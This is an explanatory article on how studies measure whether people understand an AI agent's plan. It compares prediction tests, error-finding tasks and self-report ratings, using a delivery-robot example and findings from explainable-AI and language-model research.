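# Measuring whether people understand an agent's plan: prediction tests, error-finding tests and self-report

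## What does it mean to understand an agent's plan, and what can a study measure?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to work out a course of action in advance. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes the classical form of the problem as finding a sequence of feasible actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A planner is a program that takes the starting situation, the goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for such a sequence. That sequence is the plan, and the robot or program that carries it out is the agent.

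People who work alongside an agent, or who are responsible for it, often want to know why it is doing what it is doing. A plan explanation is anything the system gives them to help them understand why, such as a sentence about why one step comes before another or a comparison with the plan they expected. Researchers who build these explanations need to know whether they worked, which is hard because researchers can observe only what a person says and does, not what the person understands.

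Much of the evidence comes from a related kind of agent, one that learns from rewards by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The agent usually ends up with a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation (Saulières, 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). It may have no written-out plan, but an observer still sees a sequence of actions leading towards a goal. A researcher can ask the same questions about that sequence, but has to run the agent to get the correct answers.

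An explanation has to change the person's mental model, which is their understanding of how the agent works and what they use to explain and predict its behavior. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) build a theory of plan explanation on this idea in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. In their theory, the agent plans with its own model of the task, and a plan that makes sense under that model can look wrong to a person who has a different one. Explaining the plan means reconciling the two models by telling the person about goals or capabilities that were missing or wrong in theirs. If that account is right, a good explanation changes what the person expects of the agent, and a test can look for those new expectations.

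### A delivery robot with a small battery

Suppose a robot works on one floor of an office building, where a single corridor loops from the front desk past a storeroom, a charging point and a laboratory, then back to the desk. The four stretches, in that order, take 4, 3, 4 and 5 units of charge. The battery can hold 10 units but has only 8 this morning. The robot starts at the desk and must bring back one parcel from the storeroom and one from the laboratory. It can carry both at once, and its planner picks the workable plan that uses the least charge.

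The plan is to drive to the storeroom (4 units left), pick up the first parcel, drive to the charging point (1 left), recharge to 10, drive to the laboratory (6 left), pick up the second parcel and return to the desk (1 left). The reverse route would fail because the robot would reach the laboratory with 3 units and need 4 to get to the charger. Suppose the system adds an explanation, "I recharge after the first parcel because I could not otherwise reach the second." A study could then check whether a person has understood in the following four ways.

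| Measure | What the person has to answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | The robot is in the storeroom with the first parcel and 4 units of charge. What does it do next? | It drives on to the charging point. |
| Counterfactual prediction | A locked door blocks the stretch between the laboratory and the desk. What does the robot do after it has the second parcel? | It turns back, recharges a second time and returns past the storeroom. |
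| Error-finding task | In an altered plan the robot passes the charging point without stopping. At which step does the plan fail? | The drive to the laboratory, which needs 4 units when the robot has 1. |
| Self-report | "I understand how the robot plans." Agree or disagree, from 1 to 5. | There is none. |

The two prediction questions follow a pattern from Gyevnar and Towers (2025), *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent is a soldier in a small grid world who protects a villager from skeletons. A participant might predict which way the soldier moves next, or which change to the map, such as bringing the villager three tiles closer, would make it act differently. They also have the participant pick the soldier's goal from a list (protect the villager, only kill skeletons, die as soon as possible). For the robot, the list might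 include saving charge, saving time and avoiding the laboratory. Sub-goals, such as getting to the charger, fall between the next step and the final goal. Gyevnar and Towers think these are useful for long tasks but admit that there is no agreed way to identify an agent's "true" sub-goal, so researchers may have to label them by hand.

### The explanation, the plan and the agent

"She understood it" can mean at least three things here. It may mean that she understood the explanation, in that she can say what the sentence about recharging means. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, divides this kind of understanding into understanding how the information is presented and understanding its content. A person can do both and still not know whether the robot could have gone to the laboratory first.

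Understanding the plan means knowing the reasons behind it, such as why the storeroom comes first and what would go wrong if the robot skipped the charger. Understanding the agent also covers plans the person has not seen. If the robot started with a full battery, it could go round the loop in either direction at the same total cost of 16 units. Its choice would depend on how the planner breaks ties, which nobody can learn from this morning's plan.

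The wider literature on explainable AI makes a similar distinction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems, notes that explaining one output and explaining a whole system may give people different kinds of understanding, perhaps through different mental processes. Philosophers call the first kind understanding-why. The manifesto also mentions a third, purely functional kind, which is knowing which output goes with which input, and suggests it may be enough for most users much of the time. For example, someone who has watched the robot for a month might know that it always stops at the charger when the battery is low.

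Whether that counts as understanding is open to dispute. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a person can replicate a process step by step without understanding what underlies it. A study of plan explanations therefore has to say whether it is testing understanding of the plan or of the agent, because a person can answer a question about a particular plan correctly and still not understand the agent.

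### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose avoiding the philosophical argument by treating understanding as a set of abilities that a person has with respect to a system. They group these abilities into six clusters. Their running example is a program that ranks job applicants, which makes single decisions, but the clusters also apply fairly easily to the robot.

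The most basic ability is recognizing, for instance knowing what the battery symbol on the robot's display means. Assessing means noticing when something is inadequate, for instance that a plan without the recharge will strand the robot. Predicting means anticipating what the system will do. Intervening means changing something to get a chosen result, such as charging the battery fully beforehand so that the laboratory can come first. Explaining means describing the causes or workings in one's own words, and designing, the highest ability, means specifying a system that does the job. Speith and colleagues draw the clusters as a pyramid, with intervening and explaining on the same level, but they treat the order as a tendency, so a person may have a higher ability and lack a lower one. Not every explanation should aim for the top level, since what a person needs depends on what the understanding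 is for.

Two of their distinctions are important for measurement. The first is between assessing and predicting. A person can spot a bad output without being able to predict it, and predicting depends more on knowing the particular system. In the robot example, anyone who can subtract 4 from 1 can find the fault in the altered plan without knowing how the planner works, but answering the full-battery question requires some knowledge of the planner. An error-finding task and a prediction task therefore may not measure the same thing.

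The second distinction is between predicting what follows from given conditions and intervening, which means working out what conditions would produce a wanted result. Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for both, so two studies that report a counterfactual test may have given people quite different tasks. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) has people consider how the output would change if the input changed, which is prediction, the sense used in the table above. Gyevnar and Towers ask which change to the situation would bring about a different action, which is intervention.

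Speith and colleagues consider several objections to this approach. Someone may understand a system but lack the words to explain it, so failing to explain it does not prove a lack of understanding. Conversely, a person can repeat an explanation without understanding it, or guess right when the system has only a few possible outputs. Speith and colleagues reply that these don't count as really explaining or predicting, and that a careful study can tell the difference by having people rephrase the explanation or predict across a range of changed cases. They also grant that, on a demanding philosophical view, any such test is a fallible sign of understanding. A more radical critic, the philosopher Maya Krishnan, would drop the concept and directly pursue the results people want, such as fairness. For the robot, that would mean checking whether the parcels arrive. Speith and colleagues answer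 that the same gaps in understanding recur across many different aims, so it is useful to describe them separately. That seems right for research on explanations, though it leaves open how closely any one ability corresponds to the results.

They argue that a valid test should rule out self-reports, including ratings, because a self-report cannot separate a person's sense of understanding from the abilities that should come with it.

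### Tested and self-reported understanding

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 papers with user studies, mostly about systems that make single decisions, and distinguishes objective from subjective understanding. Studies measure objective understanding through tasks with a right answer, such as predicting the system's output or saying which features of the input most affected that output, and subjective understanding through questionnaires and ratings. Plainer names for the two are tested understanding and self-reported understanding.

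Rong and colleagues list 25 papers that tested understanding and 22 that collected self-reports of it, but only nine appear under both headings. Most of these studies therefore could not compare people's self-reported understanding with their tested understanding. The two may differ, since the survey found that explanations generally raised self-reported understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding. Rong and colleagues also classify the detection of undesired behaviour under usability rather than understanding, whereas Speith and colleagues would call it assessing. A reader who looks only under "understanding" will therefore miss most of the error-finding studies.

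Gyevnar and Towers argue for tests but still recommend collecting self-reports, because they record which explanations people like and may be relevant to whether people adopt a system. Comparing self-reports with test scores can also reveal who is confidently wrong. A person who gives the delivery robot a 5 and then sends it to the laboratory with 8 units of charge is in a worse position than one who gives it a 2 and asks a colleague.

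A test can have a right answer and still be unrealistic. Almost nobody's job is to predict a robot's next move from a list of options. Such a test is a proxy task, a simplified exercise that stands in for the real use of the agent. The idea goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations into three kinds. In the first, real users do the real task. For example, the staff who dispatch the robot use its explanations during a shift, and the researchers count stranded robots. In the second, people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, which costs less and lets volunteers with no special training take part. The third involves no people and measures a formal property of the explanation, such as its length.

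Doshi-Velez and Kim call the second kind "simplified tasks" and reserve "proxy tasks" for the third. Here, "proxy task" always means the second kind, a simplified test on people. One of their examples is forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and must say what the system will output, whether or not that output is correct. If a bug would make the robot drive past the charger, the right prediction is that it will drive past the charger. Someone who answers with what the robot ought to do gets it wrong.

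They left open the question of which features a simplified task must share with the real one. A good score on such a proxy task is primarily evidence about that task, and it is evidence about anything else only to the extent that someone has checked how the two are related.

### How rarely anyone asks people

Most papers that propose an explanation method involve no participants, so they never face these choices. A survey by Milani and colleagues found user studies in 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (22 per cent), a count that Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) cite in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. Saulières, covering papers up to 2024, found them in 55 of 238 (23 per cent). The newer survey drew partly on the older one's papers, so the two samples overlap and comparing them reveals little about a trend. An earlier review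 by Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 studies and named this as a main limitation of the field.

One published estimate for explainable AI as a whole is far lower. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject in a large database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms suggesting that people took part in an evaluation. The team read those 253 and confirmed a human study in 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total.

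The figure is probably much too low. The search looked for words like "user" or "human" just before words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but the second list left out "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may be off, and note that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7 per cent. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, which put the share at one in five, close to the reinforcement learning counts. About a fifth is a safer estimate, at least for work at established venues.

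Suh and colleagues set aside 16 of the 253 papers as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 109 had no evaluation with people, although their abstracts used the vocabulary of one. Of the 128 that had one, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many of the 128 simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, which is a self-report on a two-point scale.

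## How is understanding tested by asking people to predict the agent?

In a prediction test, people study how an agent behaves and then say what it will do in a situation they have not seen. The researchers hide the agent's move until everyone has answered and score each answer against it. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, ran such a test with an enlarged game of tic-tac-toe, in which a player needs four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. (The paper also gives the number of possible moves as 144, but a player only ever chooses a square.)

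In the learning phase, 86 people who did not study computer science watched a program called Sky play three games, and could step through the moves and rewind as they liked. Some saw only the board. Others also saw explanations in the form of one or more of three charts showing how highly Sky had scored each square. At four points in a further game, the software locked the button for the next move until participants had predicted Sky's move by picking a square from a menu and had written down their reasons.

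The test situation has to be new because people could otherwise answer from memory. Keeping the answers hidden is harder with a plan than with separate decisions, since each new situation reveals what the agent did in the last one. People therefore keep learning during the test, so early and late questions don't measure quite the same thing.

Researchers also have to decide whether people may look at the explanation while they answer. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict how a program would classify wines or mushrooms, which is a single decision, not a plan. One group learned from a small decision tree and another from a list of numerical weights. For mushrooms, people in the tree group were right 79 per cent of the time with the tree on the screen and 64 per cent from memory. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Testing under only one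 of these conditions can therefore favor one kind of explanation. The researchers also excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results come from people who could already read the explanations.

### What the participant has to predict

The delivery robot, with its two parcels to collect and its small battery, can serve for all the main variants.

| What the person predicts | Question about the robot | What it captures | What it misses over a long plan |
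|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | It is in the storeroom with 4 units left. What does it do next? | Whether the person can follow one decision | The reason for the step, and everything after it |
| Next several actions | What are its next four steps? | The order of the steps and how they depend on each other | Which misunderstanding caused a wrong answer |
| Sub-goal | What must it reach before it can go to the laboratory? | How the plan divides into stages | The steps within each stage |
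| Overall goal | Is it trying to save charge, save time or avoid the laboratory? | What the plan is for | How the robot will get there |
| Choice given a state and an explanation | The screen shows the situation and the robot's reason. What does it choose? | Whether the person can apply the explanation | Whether the person could manage without it |
| Counterfactual prediction | A door is locked. What does the robot do instead? | Which facts the plan depends on | Facts that the question leaves unchanged |

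Questions about the agent's next action are the easiest to score, but many steps in a plan are obvious. For example, nearly everyone will predict that a robot will pick up the parcel once it reaches the storeroom. Researchers can restrict the test to steps where the agent has a real choice, but the score is then no longer the share of the agent's overall behavior that a person can predict.

Asking people to predict several steps at once makes scoring harder. The robot's full plan has seven steps: drive to the storeroom, pick up, drive to the charger, recharge, drive to the laboratory, pick up, drive to the desk. Suppose someone lists all of them except the first pick-up. If the lists are compared position by position, only the first step matches, so a single omission reduces the score to 1 out of 7. Counting the corrections needed to repair the list would be fairer, because one insertion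 fixes it. Small error rates also add up over a plan. Someone who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will get all seven right only about 48 per cent of the time (0.9 to the seventh power).

A goal question avoids this problem, and Towers, Du and colleagues based their comparison of explanation methods on it. But it works only when different goals would lead to different behavior. This morning, a robot trying to save time would take the same route as one trying to save charge, since the reverse route would strand it. A person who has seen only this plan has no basis for choosing between the two goals, so a wrong answer wouldn't indicate how well they understood the plan.

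A test that uses counterfactual questions should include some changes that alter the agent's plan and some that don't. If every change alters the plan, people soon learn to answer that it will. When the agent is a robot, the question should also specify which part of the new plan people have to predict, because a single locked door can change every later step.

### Correcting for guesses

People can get some answers right by guessing, and how many depends on the number of options. The usual correction rescales the score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1:

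corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four equally likely options, chance is 0.25, so someone who gets 40 per cent right scores (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2. On yes-or-no questions, where chance is 0.5, the same 40 per cent gives −0.2. A clearly negative score over many questions suggests that people have a definite but wrong idea of the agent, since people with no idea would score around zero.

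Chance is one divided by the number of options only if the right answers are spread evenly. If the robot drives forward in 70 per cent of the test situations, a person who always answers "forward" gets 70 per cent right without understanding anything. Against that baseline, an accuracy of 76 per cent gives a corrected score of only 0.2. The corrected score can also exceed the share of questions to which a person knew the answer. Someone who can always rule out two of four options, and guesses between the other two, will average 50 per cent and score 0.33 without being sure of any answer.

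People can also score well by using common sense, without understanding the agent. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people on programs that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as high or low. The programs were right more than 80 per cent of the time, so participants could have predicted their answers quite well by judging each review themselves. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test items so that the program was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Similarly, a test on a robot could include equal numbers of steps where the robot does something sensible and steps where it does something odd. This separates knowledge of the agent from common sense, but the score does not show how well people would predict the robot in normal use.

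### Answer leakage

The delivery robot's explanation was "I recharge after the first parcel because I could not otherwise reach the second." If a test then asks what the robot does once it has the first parcel, people can copy the answer from the explanation, a problem called answer leakage. The locked-door question is safer, because the explanation does not mention doors or what the robot does after the second parcel.

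In the original form of the test, Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, people saw an explanation of the same item whose output they had to predict, so the explanation could leak the answer. Hase and Bansal pointed out that many explanations reveal the output. For example, the popular method LIME lists the features that weighed most in a decision and gives a predicted probability for the result. Hase and Bansal also found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explaining and testing.

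Their forward test has four phases. Participants first study 16 examples with the program's answers but no explanations. They then put the examples away and predict the program's answers for 16 or 32 new items. Next they study the same 16 examples with explanations, and finally they predict the answers for the same new items again. No explanation refers to a test item, and the first round of predictions measures how well each person does without explanations. In the counterfactual version, participants see an item and the program's answer and predict the answer to an edited copy, first without and then with an explanation of the original. Half of the edits leave the answer unchanged.

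Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers from 32 students on five explanation methods. With LIME, accuracy on the income data rose by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, from about 63 per cent. The margins of error were around 9 or 10 points, and only these two of the twenty comparisons reported passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so even these two are uncertain.

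They attribute any improvement between the rounds to the explanations. This claim is a little too strong, because by the second round people have also seen the examples and test items again. A group that did both rounds without seeing an explanation would show how much of the gain comes from repetition. Some participants also said they struggled to remember what they had learned once the examples were gone, so the forward test partly measures memory.

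Separating the items is harder for plans because the steps depend on each other, so an explanation of one step often mentions a later one, as the robot's explanation does. A researcher would have to check each question against everything the participants have read, or test them on a different plan by the same agent.

### Choosing the answer key

The right answer to "What will it do?" is not always obvious, because many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the agent but does not always match its behavior. Suppose the robot's explanation is a rule of thumb, "I recharge whenever I have less than half my battery." It is in the storeroom with 4 units left when someone cancels the laboratory parcel. According to the rule, it should go to the charger, but the planner sends it straight back to the desk, which takes exactly 4 units. A person who answers "the charger" has understood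 the explanation but predicted the robot's action incorrectly.

Rawshan and colleagues state explicitly that a participant's answer can match the AI's answer or that of the simplified model behind the explanation. They chose test items on which the two agreed 90 per cent of the time, scored people against the AI, and left out the other score as redundant. The other score is not entirely redundant, because someone who follows the explanation perfectly would score 100 per cent against the simplified model but 90 per cent against the AI. Only the items on which the two disagree can distinguish a person who has learned how the AI answers from one who has learned how the simplified model answers. These make up about four of each participant's 40 forward trials, too few to judge individuals but enough to compare groups.

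The difference matters more in their counterfactual task, where people changed one property of a wine or mushroom to make the AI give the other answer. On wines, people given weights succeeded 44 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people given the decision tree. Rawshan and colleagues also used a computer to simulate how people reason with each explanation. In the simulation, moving a property just past the tree's threshold rarely changed the AI's verdict on a wine, which suggests that the tree put the threshold in the wrong place. Participants could therefore understand the tree perfectly and still fail the task.

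A study should score people's predictions against the agent's behavior if it tests whether they can predict the agent, and against the explanation's simplified model if it tests whether they understood the explanation. Reporting both scores would show whether people predicted poorly because they misunderstood the explanation or because it misdescribed the agent.

Some agents respond differently to the same input on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of themselves, notes that these models can do so and argues against treating a single run as definitive. If an agent goes left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent, even the best forecaster will be right only 70 per cent of the time. Researchers can run the agent repeatedly to find that limit and judge people against it.

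### Floor effects, ceiling effects and partial credit

In the board-game study, 10 of the 86 participants got the first prediction right, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. A question that almost everyone fails has a floor effect, and one that almost everyone passes has a ceiling effect. Neither kind of question can show whether one explanation works better than another, because scores barely vary between participants. The study found no significant differences between its eight groups when predictions were scored as right or wrong.

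Three right answers out of 86 is about what random guessing would produce on a board of that size, but people's choices followed a pattern. On the second prediction, 61.6 per cent chose the same square, which Sky ranked among its top four but did not take. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore propose partial credit, using the agent's own scores to decide how wrong an answer is.

**Loss in value** is the difference between the agent's estimate for the action it took and its estimate for the action the person predicted:

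loss in value = V(agent's action) − V(predicted action)

Sky's value for a square is its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. On the first prediction, the best square had a value of 0.2118 and the second-best 0.2009, so a person who chose the second-best square was off by 0.0109. On the second prediction, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so the same mistake put a person off by 0.0427, about four times as much.

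**Loss in rank** uses only the agent's order of preference:

loss in rank = | R(agent's action) − R(predicted action) |

By rank, choosing the second-best square is an error of 1 in both cases. (The published formula has no absolute-value bars and would give −1 here, but the reported results are all zero or positive.) Ranks are useful when the agent's values have no clear meaning, but they don't show how far apart the options are. Koujalgi and colleagues also rescored an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues, in which a game-playing agent chose which of four areas to attack. For one decision, the agent expected 31, −28, −284 and −313 points from the four areas. Choosing the second-best area is an error of 59 points, and choosing the third-best is an error of 315. By rank, these errors are 1 and 2.

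Researchers can also group ranks into letter grades. In the board game, people got an A for predicting a square among Sky's top four, a B for one of the next four, and an F for anything from seventeenth place down. Most people got an A on the second prediction, although only three were right.

**Modified rank-biased overlap** compares two ranked lists and gives one score to a whole group. The agent's list, T, contains all the actions in its order of preference. The group's list, S, contains the actions that people predicted, with the most popular first. Write S(d) and T(d) for the first d entries of each list, |S| for the length of the group's list and k for the length of the agent's:

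mRBO = pᵏ × |S(k) ∩ T(k)| / |S| + ((1 − p) / p) × Σ pᵈ × |S(d) ∩ T(d)| / min(|S|, d), summed from d = 1 to k

At each depth d, the formula takes the share of entries that the lists have in common. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how much the top of the list counts. On the fourth prediction, most of the group without explanations chose the agent's best square and the rest chose its third best. The lists therefore agreed fully at depth 1, half at depth 2 and fully from depth 3 on. With p = 0.9, depth 2 has a weight of 0.09, so the group lost half of that and scored 0.955. The "min" and the division by |S| are modifications that stop a short list from losing points for being short. Under the unmodified formula, a group in which everyone was right scored only 0.57.

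A single score per group is easy to report, but it doesn't show variation between individuals that a statistical test could use. The score also depends only on how the options rank by votes, so a ten-to-one vote and a six-to-five vote produce the same list and score.

One partial-credit measure, loss in rank, showed one significant difference between the groups. On the first prediction, people who saw two particular charts together chose squares that averaged 15 places from Sky's choice, compared with 5 to 11 places in the other groups (p = .042). With several measures and four predictions to test, one result so close to the significance threshold could easily be due to chance. In the rescored experiment, which had 124 participants and 14 decisions, neither loss in value nor loss in rank differed significantly between the groups.

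Koujalgi and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish two causes of floors and ceilings. One is right-or-wrong scoring that treats a near miss as a complete failure. Partial credit can help with this. The other is that nearly everyone gives the same answer, so no scoring rule can separate them. The fourth prediction was easy because the right move won the game. On the second and third predictions, most people made the same mistake or one of a few. In such cases, researchers can choose better questions by trying them out beforehand.

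*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025), a later workshop paper, reports more success. It compared two versions of a game-playing agent's explanations, with 69 people making 17 predictions each. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the versions on one prediction. Loss in value, taken as an absolute difference, showed differences on six, although the paper identifies these by eye from charts. The newer version included a list of the agent's five best options at its previous move. The list was popular, and it helped when the game continued in the same way. When the latest move had changed the game, people still chose from the outdated list and did worse. An explanation of one step can mislead people about the next, and an average over all the predictions could have hidden this.

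The paper's larger aim is to inform explanations that adapt to the user and the situation. The study's explanations did not adapt, but Hamid and colleagues used the finer scores to see which people each version worked badly for. On one prediction, for example, the new version hurt people with one set of problem-solving habits more than people with another.

A planner can usually compute the cost of the best plan that begins with each possible action, and researchers can use those costs to calculate loss in value. This solves the problem of ties. When the robot starts with a full battery and both directions cost the same, a person who predicts the one it did not take loses nothing. But some actions lead to no workable plan. If the robot set off for the laboratory with too little charge, it would never arrive, so that action has no finite cost and the researcher has to invent a penalty.

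A more basic problem is that partial credit rewards people for choosing good actions. A strong tic-tac-toe player will pick squares that a competent agent also values, without knowing anything about that agent. It helps to include a comparison group that sees no explanation, and to test people on situations where the agent's preferences differ from a good player's.

### Predicting language models from their own explanations

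Several papers in 2026 tested whether language models' plain-word explanations of their own answers help anyone predict the models' behavior. These papers use single questions rather than plans, but they follow the counterfactual procedure and add some useful controls.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then had to say how the first would answer about a patient who differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The team used 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors, and measured the result with a formula of the same shape as the chance correction:

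normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It did not swerve, and explained that it avoided taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

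Random variation in the models' answers explained only part of the remaining error. For one model, the best possible predictor would have reached a gain of 78 per cent, but the measured gain was 36 per cent.

An explanation can also help a predictor by making the question easier, regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues checked this by substituting explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by only 2 to 4 percentage points of normalized gain, out of totals between 30 and 36, so other models' explanations provided most of the benefit. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with questions about short passages of text. Seeing the step-by-step reasoning that a model had written before answering raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with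 3 to 4 for a justification written afterwards. But one model's reasoning, which added 24 points for predicting that model, still added 18 on average for predicting the others.

The same confusion can arise with the robot. An explanation that describes the building and the length of each corridor might help people work out a good route for themselves. They would then predict any sensible robot better, and their higher scores would be mistaken for evidence that the explanation had taught them about this one. Swapping in another agent's explanation of the same plan would be a good control.

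Both studies used language models as predictors, which are cheaper than people and can answer thousands of questions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that these models can predict without using the explanation, in which case their accuracy is little evidence of how the explanation would affect a human reader.

Hong and Roth did test people in another paper from the same year, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers, and asked them to predict its answer to a variation of each question. Accuracy was 61.4 per cent without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them, or 0.23 and 0.27 after correcting for chance. The difference is about 15 more right answers in 700, which could be luck. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

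Language models acting as predictors gained much more on the wider set of questions, about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that the volunteers also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. Results from model predictors are therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation will help people.

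The volunteers' written reasons suggest why the explanations helped them so little. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. When the new question changed a condition the explanation did not mention, they had no basis for a prediction. Sometimes a plausible detail led them to change an answer they had already got right. Hong and Roth describe a volunteer who noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers dangerous.

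## How is understanding tested by asking people to find errors?

The person who approves the delivery robot's route each morning has to judge whether the plan will work. They don't have to predict the robot's next move, because the plan lists every step. An error-finding task tests that judgement by asking people to study a plan, or a record of what an agent did, and detect, locate or correct a fault. This is closer to real supervision than choosing an agent's next move from a list, but a good score doesn't necessarily show that someone understood the plan, since people can also find faults by knowing the subject or redoing the job themselves.

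### Noticing, locating, explaining and correcting

"Find the error" can mean at least four different tasks. In the altered plan, where the robot passes the charging point without stopping, a person could be asked only to notice that something is wrong, or to locate the fault by pointing to the drive to the laboratory. They could also be asked to explain that the drive takes 4 units when the robot has 1, or to correct the plan by putting the recharge back.

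People can notice an error and still fail to reach the right answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. A study would therefore have counted three successes or none, depending on whether it scored noticing or the final answer.

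Researchers therefore need to ask separate questions, in an order that doesn't give the answers away. People who are asked "At which step does the plan fail?" learn from the question that it fails. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people with no expertise in machine learning watched a normal and a flawed agent each play a complete game. They first said which agent had a malfunction, or that they couldn't tell, and then described what was wrong with it. After seeing explanations, they answered both questions again. Since only one agent was flawed, people couldn't improve their scores by suspecting both.

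The location of a fault can be ambiguous. In the altered plan, the drive to the laboratory is the first step that the robot cannot carry out, but someone who picks the charging point has found where the plan went wrong. Researchers have to decide beforehand whether they want the first step that fails or the step where a change would prevent the failure. Some faults are tied to a condition rather than a step. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students investigated a simulated car that drove normally until a certain event made it behave differently, and they had to identify that event.

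*ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids the dispute over where the error is by testing the correction. A reviewer names one step of a failed run and one action to put in its place. The software returns the environment to its state just before that step, takes the new action and lets the agent continue alone. It does this several times, and the score is the share of replays in which the agent completes the task. A correction at any step can score well if it leads the agent to complete the task. The reviewers are AI models, but the same scoring would work for people. Researchers would need to replay each run without any correction too, because an agent whose behavior varies might succeed the second time anyway. The test doesn't measure whether reviewers notice that a run failed, because they learn this at the start.

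For a plan like the delivery robot's, a program can check any proposed correction by going through the steps. Suppose someone restores the recharge but sends the robot home from the laboratory the way it came, with another recharge on the way. That plan works, but the driving uses 22 units of charge instead of 16. It makes sense to record separately whether a correction works and what it costs. (Some studies go further and score plans that people write themselves, which is a different skill from finding a fault in someone else's.)

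### What can be wrong with a plan

Planning research has exact terms for most of these faults. As Sreedharan and colleagues define them, a precondition is something that must be true before an action can happen, such as having enough charge for a drive. A plan is valid if carrying out its steps reaches the goal, and optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost. The altered plan has an unmet precondition. A plan that leaves out the second pick-up misses the goal, even though the robot can carry out every remaining step and gets back to the desk. The 22-unit route is valid but not optimal.

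A wrong assumption is harder to see because it may not show in the plan. If the planner has no record that the charging point is out of order, the original plan is still valid and optimal given the planner's information, but it will strand the robot. Only someone with information about the building that the planner lacks can find the fault.

Finding each of these faults takes a different kind of work. A person can find an unmet precondition by following the battery level down the list until it runs out, and a missed goal by comparing the last situation with the task. Inefficiency is harder to find because nothing goes wrong. The person has to think of a more efficient plan, and to be sure that a plan is optimal, they would have to rule out every alternative. Whether a plan is inefficient can also depend on the circumstances. For example, if someone locks the door between the laboratory and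 the desk, the 22-unit route becomes the best available. A high score on finding one kind of fault is therefore weak evidence that a person can find the others.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, sort faults by how they appear in the plan, as missing, incorrect, misordered or unnecessary steps. They had 214 people review AI-written plans for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article, along with a draft based on each plan. One plan had an incorrect step, one lacked a step, one had irrelevant steps and two were sound. Each kind of error appeared in only one task, so the results can't show which kind is hardest to find. The drafts also repeated the errors in the plans, so people may have found an error by reading the draft, with little thought about the plan.

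### Planted and naturally occurring errors

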